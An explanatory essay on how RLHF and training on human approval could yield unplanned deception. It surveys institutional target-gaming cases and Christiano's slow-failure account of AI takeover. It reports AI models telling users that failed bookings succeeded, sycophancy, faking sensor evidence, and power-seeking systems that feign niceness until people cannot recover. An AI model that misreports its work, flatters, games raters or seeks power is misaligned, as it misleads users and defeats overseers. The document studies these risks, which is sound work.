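# How training AI on human approval could produce manipulation nobody planned: the slow-failure accounts and the evidence

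## Approval as a training signal

Companies train AI assistants partly on human approval. People rate the assistant's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. Some researchers argue that this could produce systems that mislead the people who rate them, even though neither the developer nor the system planned it. They argue that, on a large enough scale, this could cause people to lose control of their own affairs.

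A user asks an assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant reports the failure, the annoyed user clicks thumbs-down. If it writes "your flight is booked", the user clicks thumbs-up and learns the truth later. A developer who trains on those clicks makes the false reply more likely. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set up this situation with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and their model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

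The thumbs-up is a form of approval, meaning any favourable human judgement used as a signal, such as a rating, a preference between two answers, a purchase or a vote. The outcome is the result that the person giving approval cares about, in this case a seat on the plane. The developer uses approval as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure. The approval-outcome gap is the difference between how good people judge something to be and how good it is.

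For most bookings, the user's approval closely matches the outcome. The tool works, the assistant reports the booking, and the pleased user has a ticket, which is why approval is useful for training. Approval and outcome differ when a booking fails because the user can't see the tool call and gives approval before experiencing the consequences.

### From ratings to rewards

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model that imitates their judgments, rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the usual procedure to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made it.

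The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a range of requests. The researchers then tuned an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. Next, a contractor saw between four and nine of the model's answers to one prompt and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair records which answer the contractor preferred, not whether either was correct. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown.

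The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings and scores outputs during the rest of the training. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two scores matches the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

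If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't rate the answers at this stage. The algorithm also subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the answers move away from those the model would have given before this step. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

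Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained on human approval, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on approval improved something people care about, at least on that measure, and any account of its dangers has to allow for that.

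RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer method used alongside it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs, replaces the human judge. Approval remains important where no such check exists, which includes most advice, most explanations and nearly everything to do with tone.

### What we want, what people say, what the reward model predicts

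*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are all called "reward" in this process. The oracle reward reflects what we want, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Careful experts with unlimited time could often determine it, but they are too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is the rating that actual judges give, and these are usually individuals with a few minutes who take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and in most RLHF the training algorithm uses only this one.

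Ouyang and colleagues' tests of the InstructGPT reward models give some idea of the distance between the human reward and the proxy reward. The models predicted the choices of contractors from the group they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of contractors from a new group about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would have.

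None of these figures shows whether the contractors were right. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it. The model could do well by fitting their judgements even if those judgements failed to capture what the researchers cared about.

A language model that exploits a flaw in the reward model tends to produce something odd, such as a string of rare words that happens to raise the score, so people notice and discard the model. One that exploits a flaw in the human judges also passes human evaluation, which is why Wen and colleagues consider this case more harmful. The booking lie is an example of the second kind. Even a reward model that predicted every click correctly would reward it, so better prediction of human judgement cannot close this part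 of the gap.

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies here through selection pressure, because any process that keeps what scores well will accumulate whatever raises the score. Training on human approval can therefore reinforce a lie that nobody planned, if the lie occasionally appears among the model's answers and people rate it higher than the truth.

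### Paid evaluators and users

InstructGPT's contractors passed a screening test, worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. But most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor might misread what the customer had wanted. Users know what they asked for, and many eventually find out whether they got it. Their feedback is also free to the developer and, as Williams and colleagues point out, fits the developer's commercial interest in satisfied users.

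In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argued that expert annotators with guidelines do not represent the people who use an assistant. They instead used the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to replies, which about one message in a thousand receives. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, which is itself a proxy. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

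In live tests, with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The replies became noticeably more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell, more so with the larger weight. Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and when the researchers optimized too heavily for hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal even when it is the right response, so in these cases approval understates how good the answer was.

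A troubling difference between evaluators and users is that a model has more information about users. The prompt normally contains nothing about the contractor who will rate the answer, so only tricks that work on contractors in general can raise the score. A user has typed out their opinions and worries, and a memory feature may carry these over from earlier conversations. Training on users' clicks can therefore reward a model for behaving differently towards trusting people than towards sceptical ones.

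Williams and colleagues call feedback gameable if harmful or misleading behaviour can make it more positive. They expect all human feedback to be gameable to some degree, and feedback from users to be more gameable than feedback from annotators. They note an exception where developers have annotators chat with the model before rating it, because those conversations reveal the same kind of information as conversations with users.

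An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-studied product of training on approval. An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates a user more than the facts support. Researchers' definitions vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire-based measure, credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of sycophancy as giving answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

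Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, find this too narrow, since an assistant can mislead by praise or omission without asserting anything false. They set three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth alone does not meet the third condition. It is kind to tell a nervous speaker that nerves are normal, but sycophantic to tell them that a muddled talk is brilliant.

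The evidence that RLHF makes models agreeable because people like agreement is weaker than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences to measure how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

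The results are less reassuring where the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. This is consistent with the idea that users are easier to please with agreement than paid evaluators are. But the collections differ in many other ways, and across all topics combined, the crowdworkers favoured agreement most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a collection full of correct claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

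The largest effect they found in deployment occurred without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with someone else had a similar effect, so the models were not simply tailoring their answers to the user.

Sycophancy is only part of the problem. The assistant that invents a booking does so because the false report earns a better rating. A test for flattery could easily miss this, because the assistant is not agreeing with anything the user believes.

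### Slow failure and two kinds of persuasion

The larger worry is what happens when such systems run much of an economy or a government. In a slow failure, people lose control gradually, and most of them never recognise any one moment as the failure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known account. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" driven by the pursuit of what is easy to measure. He returned to the theme in 2021 with a story in which the warning systems report no trouble.

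Unplanned manipulation is influence that works by misleading or exploiting people and exists because something rewarded it, even though no agent set out to produce it. The booking lie is a small example.

In deliberate superpersuasion, one agent uses persuasive skill far above human level to reach a goal of its own. For example, an AI system might talk its operators into handing over a password because it needs the access for some further purpose.

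How seriously to take the slow-failure accounts depends on three questions. Does training on approval teach models to mislead real people outside experiments designed to show it? Can anyone detect the misleading behavior when the ratings look good and there may be no hidden intention to find? And if it happens, will disappointed users, rival companies or regulators correct it in time?

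## Before AI: institutions that managed the reported figure instead of the outcome

Managers rewarded people for good scores long before developers rewarded models for them. In several cases an inspector or auditor later counted what had happened, so we can compare the reported figure with the outcome.

### Ridgway, Goodhart and Campbell

V. F. Ridgway collected early examples in a 1956 paper on the harmful effects of performance measures. In one, which James Martin describes in his summary of the paper, a public employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. They held quick interviews and found jobs for very few applicants. In another, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so late in the month they picked easy cases and left urgent, difficult ones waiting.

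Ridgway doubted that more measures would solve the problem, because an employee with several targets has to guess how much of one to give up for another. A weighted average removes the guesswork, but when the US Air Force used one to rate its crews, it set them against each other and distorted what they told their superiors. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, he also argued that even when a measure carried no reward and was introduced purely for information, staff would take it as a sign of which parts of the job mattered.

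Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each country chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that it was a throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular wording about measures and targets is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

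Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may therefore choose not to intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it is supposed to track. This claim, now called Campbell's law, is broader than Goodhart's remark because it predicts damage to the work as well as to the statistics.

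Campbell's examples included the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Police under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They could also promise a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence if he confessed to unsolved burglaries. These confessions raised the clearance rate, and the burglar who confessed to the most crimes could get the lightest sentence. Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell was citing, believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

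### Paying for one task when the job has two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some of them. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. The model assumes that people enjoy work up to a point, so the employee puts some effort into every task even without a bonus.

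Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on skills that the test covers and 20 on open discussion, which it doesn't. After the school offers a bonus for test results, the teacher works two more hours a week, spending 30 hours on test skills and 12 on discussion.

Whether the pupils are better off depends on the value of the lost discussion. If an hour of discussion is worth two units to them and an hour of test preparation one, the total falls from 60 units to 54. If both are worth one unit, it rises from 40 to 42. In this example each extra hour of test preparation costs 0.8 hours of discussion, and a bonus benefits the pupils only if

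value of an extra measured hour > 0.8 × value of an unmeasured hour

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general form of this condition, replacing the 0.8 with a ratio that depends on how strongly the two tasks compete for the employee's effort. The case for a bonus is stronger if the tasks support each other, so that teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning. The best bonus is smaller when the measurement is noisy or the employee dislikes risk.

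Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful. If the builder is equally happy to spend an hour on either, any bonus for punctuality will draw all his effort away from care. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed price is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest.

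The employee in these examples neglects part of the job but doesn't lie about the rest. Real employees sometimes lie as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating.

### Crimes and waiting times in Britain

Christiano used reported crime as an example in his 2019 account of slow failure, and the police in England and Wales provide a well-documented case. Forces compiled their own crime figures while under pressure to show good performance. In 2013 and 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) audited all 43 forces by comparing what the public had reported with what officers had recorded. The sample contained more than 8,000 reports, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*.

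HMIC's full report, *Crime Recording* (2014), found that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, which amounted to more than 800,000 a year. They had not recorded 33% of reported violent offences and 26% of reported sexual offences. Officers could also cancel a recorded crime if they later found that no crime had taken place. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged 664 to be wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases. In over 800 cases they found no evidence that the police had told the victim about the cancellation.

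It is less clear how much of this the targets caused. HMIC looked for dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. It mainly blamed poor supervision and officers' poor knowledge of the rules. Those problems would produce the same error if officers wanted to investigate a story before recording it. But several forces admitted that pursuing targets had distorted their recording in the past. Public Sector Executive reported that, in a survey of police staff, 39% of those who made recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures.

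The link with targets is much clearer in the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust (a local body that runs hospitals or ambulances) a public rating of zero to three stars. Trusts that missed a few key targets risked a zero rating, and their chief executives risked their jobs. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to see most patients within four hours.

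*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gathered the evidence on how trusts responded. Health inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes pass. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category, and others put more than 50%.

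Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock started when the patient came in. Patients also had to get a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals met this target by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

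In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but 77% of patients surveyed said they had.

### Phoenix and Wells Fargo

In 2011 the US Department of Veterans Affairs set its hospitals a goal of seeing patients within 14 days of the date they wanted. Schedulers entered that date, and some put in the next free appointment instead, which made the recorded wait zero. At the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, staff also left people off the official waiting list. In May 2014 the department's inspector general found 1,700 patients missing from the list.

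The inspector general then checked the records of 226 veterans who had sought a first primary care appointment. The hospital had reported that they waited 24 days on average, but the true average was 115 days. The hospital's leaders had used the understated waits in their performance appraisals, which affected awards and pay rises. Press reports linked the delays to about 40 deaths, but the inspector general could not establish that late care had caused any of them.

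Executives at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, promoted a goal of eight products per household, gave branches sales quotas, and reported the average to investors as a sign of customer loyalty. Employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, announced that staff might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards without permission. The bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the bureau, another federal regulator and the city of Los Angeles.

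The bank treated each new product as a sign of customers' approval, even when an employee had opened the account without asking the customer. Investors saw the number of products grow but could not tell which ones customers had chosen.

### Falsification on orders and practices that spread

Some of this was deliberate falsification. In 2001, the National Audit Office found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bevan and Hood point out that these cases ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to apparently deliberate misstatement of the figures. Auditors later spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

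The American cases were mixed as well. In a national audit after the Phoenix scandal, 13% of the schedulers interviewed said that a supervisor or someone else had told them to enter a date other than the one the veteran wanted, which was an instruction to falsify the record. In the police case, The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* reported that HMIC had found no systematic attempt to hide the true level of crime.

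Wells Fargo shows how a practice can spread without such an order. The bank formally prohibited fake accounts and dismissed about 5,300 employees over them in five years. It also ranked employees on sales, and a 2017 investigation by its independent directors found that bonuses and promotions depended on those results. Suppose a branch manager who checks every new account misses the quota, while one who doesn't look closely meets it. The bank promotes the second manager, who trains new staff in the same habits. This can continue for years even if every executive wants honest sales, because the bank rewards reported sales and only occasionally catches the fraud.

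That is selection pressure, and it resembles how training on ratings can reinforce a false report of a booked flight. People can also learn from watching what happens to their colleagues. Bevan and Hood describe a "Gresham's law" of gaming, named after the principle that bad money drives out good. In their account, honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game the targets too. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how many NHS managers had changed this way. So the cases show that the practices spread under targets, but not how much of the spread came from promotion, imitation, or quiet encouragement by superiors.

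### What the targets achieved

Actual waiting times in England also fell. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of patients who had been waiting more than 12 months for a first planned hospital admission fell from about 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005.

When a trust reported that it had met a target, researchers needed other evidence to tell whether its performance had really improved. Bevan and Hood list four situations that would produce the same report: performance was good everywhere, performance was good only in the areas measured, staff had met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or staff had disguised a failure.

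They compared England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments had not published star ratings or threatened managers in the same way. In March 2003 almost no English patients had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The comparison's weakness is that each health service supplied its own figures. But auditors who made spot checks at 55 English trusts concluded that the errors they found did not undermine the national trends.

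The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figures exaggerated the departments' performance, but performance did improve. The evidence on ambulances is weaker because inspectors had found a third of English trusts altering their times. By 2005, 14 of the 17 English trusts with comparable data exceeded the 75% target, while the Welsh service had remained at around 50%.

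The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, later concluded that the regime of targets had worked and that waits in England fell "sharply and steadily".

An eye department in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people are estimated to have lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between trusts' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult intensive care.

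Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on how bad things were at the start. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers two equally valuable goods, happiness and beauty, that compete for limited resources. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if they began with three units of each, but a slight gain if they began with two of each. Before targets, over a fifth of NHS emergency patients waited more than four hours, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

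### How the gap came to light

The years in the table run from the introduction of the target or rule to public exposure. For Wells Fargo, they start at the earliest misconduct the directors' investigation traced.

| Case | Target | What staff did | Who was misled | Independent measure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police in England and Wales | Good performance on recorded crime | Left crimes unrecorded or wrongly cancelled them | Victims, ministers, the public | HMIC's comparison of public reports with police records | 12 (2002 recording standard to 2014) |
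| NHS ambulances | 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Altered times, stretched definitions | Government, the public | Inspectors' analysis of response times | About 1 (star ratings in 2002 to 2003); 7 from the original target |
| NHS emergency departments | Most patients within 4 hours | Kept patients in ambulances, added staff while measurement lasted | Government, the public | Survey of patients | About 3 (2001 to 2004) |
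| Phoenix veterans' hospital | Appointment within 14 days | Entered false dates, kept patients off the list | Veterans, the department, Congress | Inspector general's review of 226 records | 3 (2011 to 2014) |
| Wells Fargo | Eight products per household, branch quotas | Opened accounts without permission | Customers, investors | Review of activity in customers' accounts | 11 to a newspaper report (2002 to 2013); 14 to the penalties |

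James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police whistleblower, helped to start the police inquiry. He told a Commons committee in 2013 that his force manipulated its figures and under-recorded sexual crimes by up to 25% (Channel 4, 2014). HMIC later put the national figure at 26%. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime after deciding that the data no longer met its standards. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* connects this ruling to Patrick's claims.

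The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies responded to the committee's findings in *Crime Statistics*. It expressed surprise that anyone was surprised, since criminologists had described such practices for at least fifty years.

Sam Foote, a doctor and the whistleblower at Phoenix, wrote to the inspector general in October 2013. The story became a national scandal in April 2014, when a congressional committee and CNN took it up. By then, the inspector general's office had published 18 reports since 2005 on scheduling problems in the veterans' health system, and a senior official had circulated a list of the scheduling tricks in 2010. At Wells Fargo, internal investigators warned about fake sales in 2004, but the public learned of the pressure on staff from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation in December 2013. The city of Los Angeles sued in 2015.

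Superiors had reasons not to check the figures reported to them. Bevan and Hood note that supervisors in the Soviet Union tolerated or even encouraged false production figures because their own success depended on the same numbers. Bevan and Hood also found no systematic audit of NHS performance data, although much of it came from the trusts that the government was rating.

The problem came to light fastest in the ambulance case, where inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement visited trusts and examined individual response times. The commission no longer existed by 2006, and Bevan and Hood warned that its successor planned to rely more on statistical checks and had no staff on site at the trusts.

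## 2019: Christiano's first account of slow failure and the objections to it

Inspectors caught the ambulance trusts because they could visit, read the records and work out what staff had done. *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post by Paul Christiano, describes a society that gradually loses this ability. AI systems help run its companies, police forces and legislatures, and do well on everything people can measure.

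Christiano offered the story as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Part I of the story is about proxies, and Part II is about systems that seek power. Both parts assume that researchers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want.

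### From one vote to a whole society

Part I begins with a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for whatever would lead him to vote for her. Either method works for any goal that the campaign can easily measure within a short time.

Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The friend can't test a hundred conversations and keep the best, because no result would show which one helped. Bob might regret his vote in ten years, or never find out that it was a mistake. Christiano argues that the friend has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for Bob, and needs that understanding even to learn from experience.

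He lists several other pairs of goals like this. It is easier to measure whether someone feels less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to measure whether they say they are satisfied with their life than whether their life is good. A confident falsehood can make someone feel less uncertain, so a search for ways to make people feel less uncertain may well turn up falsehoods.

People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, but machine learning widens the difference because a computer can try far more strategies than a person can. Tobias Baumann, commenting on *What failure looks like*, asked why AI should make this worse, since organisations already pursue what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to methods that try many things and do more of what works, or that do whatever they predict will work. Both kinds of method need some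 way to measure what works. He agreed that AI need not always work this way, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

In Christiano's account, proxies for good outcomes then stop matching the outcomes. Companies serve their customers while that is the best way to make a profit, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but end up with advisers who wrongly convince them that they have. Police forces reduce complaints and make residents report feeling safer, but eventually do so by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, and later rely on convincing stories about where the world is heading, which make real problems harder to notice.

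In each case, the measure can reward persuasion. A system scores well when a customer buys, an investor feels effective, a resident feels safe or a voter approves. It can raise these scores by improving things or by changing what people believe, and the second may be the only way left once the easy improvements have run out. The system doesn't need a goal beyond its score to do this. The developers of a policing system might want safe streets, but if they compared several versions and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints, they could end up with one that discourages people from complaining.

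For a while people notice such problems and repair the proxies. They might survey crime victims instead of counting complaints, much as a survey of patients showed that English emergency departments had exaggerated their speed. But as the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs, so they use machine learning for that too. The system that makes the repairs also needs a measure of success. If its developers reward it whenever a panel of auditors prefers the new proxy to the old one, it can learn what convinces auditors. Eventually any large reform would lower the scores of millions of systems, so the systems' combined efforts to keep their scores up work against reform.

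Christiano thinks people may never agree on when things went wrong. In his scenario, many people sense that something is wrong, but the reforms they demand are poorly aimed. A country that stops using the AI systems falls behind economically and militarily, and the systems are good at making a country look prosperous. Experts disagree about whether the situation is bad, because people really do get richer for a time and much of what the systems do resembles ordinary corporate lobbying.

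### The unaligned benchmark and Part II

Christiano had worked out the core of Part I for a single machine in March 2018, when he described an "unaligned benchmark", a plausible but unsafe design for a powerful AI. He called it a benchmark because a safe design would have to perform nearly as well, or developers would be tempted to use the unsafe one.

The machine has three parts, which are trained together. The first predicts what its cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions. The second predicts how highly people would rate those actions and the resulting observations. The third searches for actions with a high predicted rating, using a method similar to that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

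As the machine improves, its human raters become unable to follow its reasons for each action and can judge only what they see on the screen. The machine can earn a high rating either by making the world better or by controlling what the sensors show. Christiano expected the second to be much easier, because an image has to meet fewer real-world constraints than an actual outcome does. For example, the machine could produce a video of a recovered patient without curing anyone.

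The raters could try asking whether people are still in control of the machine, but Christiano thought this would fail in the same way, because raters can tell only whether people appear and feel in control. A machine that kept real control while giving people the appearance of it could go on producing pleasing observations for longer.

Part II of Christiano's account describes another flaw in the benchmark. Training keeps systems that perform well, and a system seeking power for its own purposes would also perform well, because doing so would earn it trust and wide use. Developers who favour systems that seem nice would also reward those that only appear so. In Christiano's scenario, such systems stay useful until people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, and then their behaviour changes.

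In Part I, the misleading behaviour itself earns the score, so the system has no pretence to drop later. Christiano adds that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure, because an observer may not be able to tell whether a proxy has broken down completely or the system was never pursuing it.

Christiano described the Part II systems as seeking "influence", a word that caused some confusion. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman pointed out that Vox had interpreted it as skill at influencing people. Christiano agreed that the word was misleading. He meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example.

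### Dantzig's diet and two other objections

A writer using the name grue_slinky raised three objections to Part I in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), without claiming that any was decisive.

One objection, from grue_slinky, was that people usually try new methods on everything, notice where they fail and stop before the methods do much harm. The example was historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer chose. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the computer proposed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

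One commenter replied that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, whereas the systems in Part I act with some independence and make subtler mistakes. Another thought that Part I applied only once AI was responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and that this has no real historical precedent.

The objection has a further weakness. Dantzig's program ignored his opinion of the menu, so nothing kept it from proposing an absurd one. If he had trained it on his own ratings of menus, the vinegar would have disappeared quickly. The remaining faults would have been ones he couldn't notice at the table, such as a missing vitamin.

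Another objection was the lack of evidence. By the end of 2019 companies had deployed a lot of machine learning, and grue_slinky saw no particular sign of Part I. Commenters answered that AI still had little economic impact, and that biased algorithms were an early case of it because nobody can measure fairness. They also cited a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict.

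These replies are fairly weak. A biased algorithm shows that a measure can leave out something important, but not that anything has learned to mislead the people who check it. Russell described a mechanism of the right kind, but his boldest claim, that a few lines of code had helped to undermine the European Union and NATO, goes far beyond any evidence the commenters gave. The objection was reasonable in 2019, but it is weaker now because it predates InstructGPT and the chat assistants that followed.

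Finally, grue_slinky asked why Christiano had singled out measurement, since one could also write a disaster story about deep learning's dependence on huge datasets or its difficulty learning about causes. A commenter replied that progress would probably remove the other limitations and that measurement was most likely to remain, but still expected AI to learn what people mean eventually. The reply is convincing for approval, at least. A system with more data about its users and a better grasp of cause and effect would be better at winning their approval, but it would still get no signal about outcomes they can't see.

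### Ngo's misreading and the dispute that remained

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, at first took Part I to be about narrow systems that competition forces society to adopt, each trained on a simple metric. He thought such systems couldn't do what Christiano described. To hide police failures for years, a system would have to deal with surveys, journalists and determined opponents, which would require reasoning about as flexibly as a person. The worry would then be the familiar one about a capable agent with the wrong goals.

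Ngo also doubted that competition was strong enough. Big technology companies have large cash reserves, governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and politicians don't try very hard to increase even economic growth. He expected that if millions of systems pursued different simple goals, their effects would mostly cancel out.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems in Part I may understand the world in detail, but their developers work by trial and error, because they don't understand how the systems reason and have to choose between them by results. He also argued that organisations with measurable goals can gain ground without fiercer competition, as long as their advantage in reaching those goals keeps growing. Ngo then added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed the section and that Christiano apparently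 hadn't intended this reading, but he kept some of his doubts.

The rest of their discussion was about what a system learns when people reward it for following instructions. Ngo expected it to learn to follow instructions in general, including instructions to pursue something hard to measure. Christiano thought it might equally well learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Both would produce the same behavior until the system has a chance to fool the rater. Ngo was hopeful because systems are bad at fooling people for most of their training, so they may learn to follow instructions first.

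Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about checks that come after training. Ngo suggested that thousands of researchers might spend years studying what a deployed system does. This feedback would be too expensive to use in training, he argued, so the system would never have learned to fool those researchers. Christiano answered that developers would look for training methods that produce systems that do well in these studies too, so they would also be selecting for good results in the studies. Ngo thought this selection would be weak, since each round takes years.

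Neither side had data. Christiano said the chance that a serious effort would teach systems the intended rule was at least 25% or 50% when he was arguing with pessimists, and at most 50% or 75% when he was arguing with optimists.

### Could AI help people to undo the damage?

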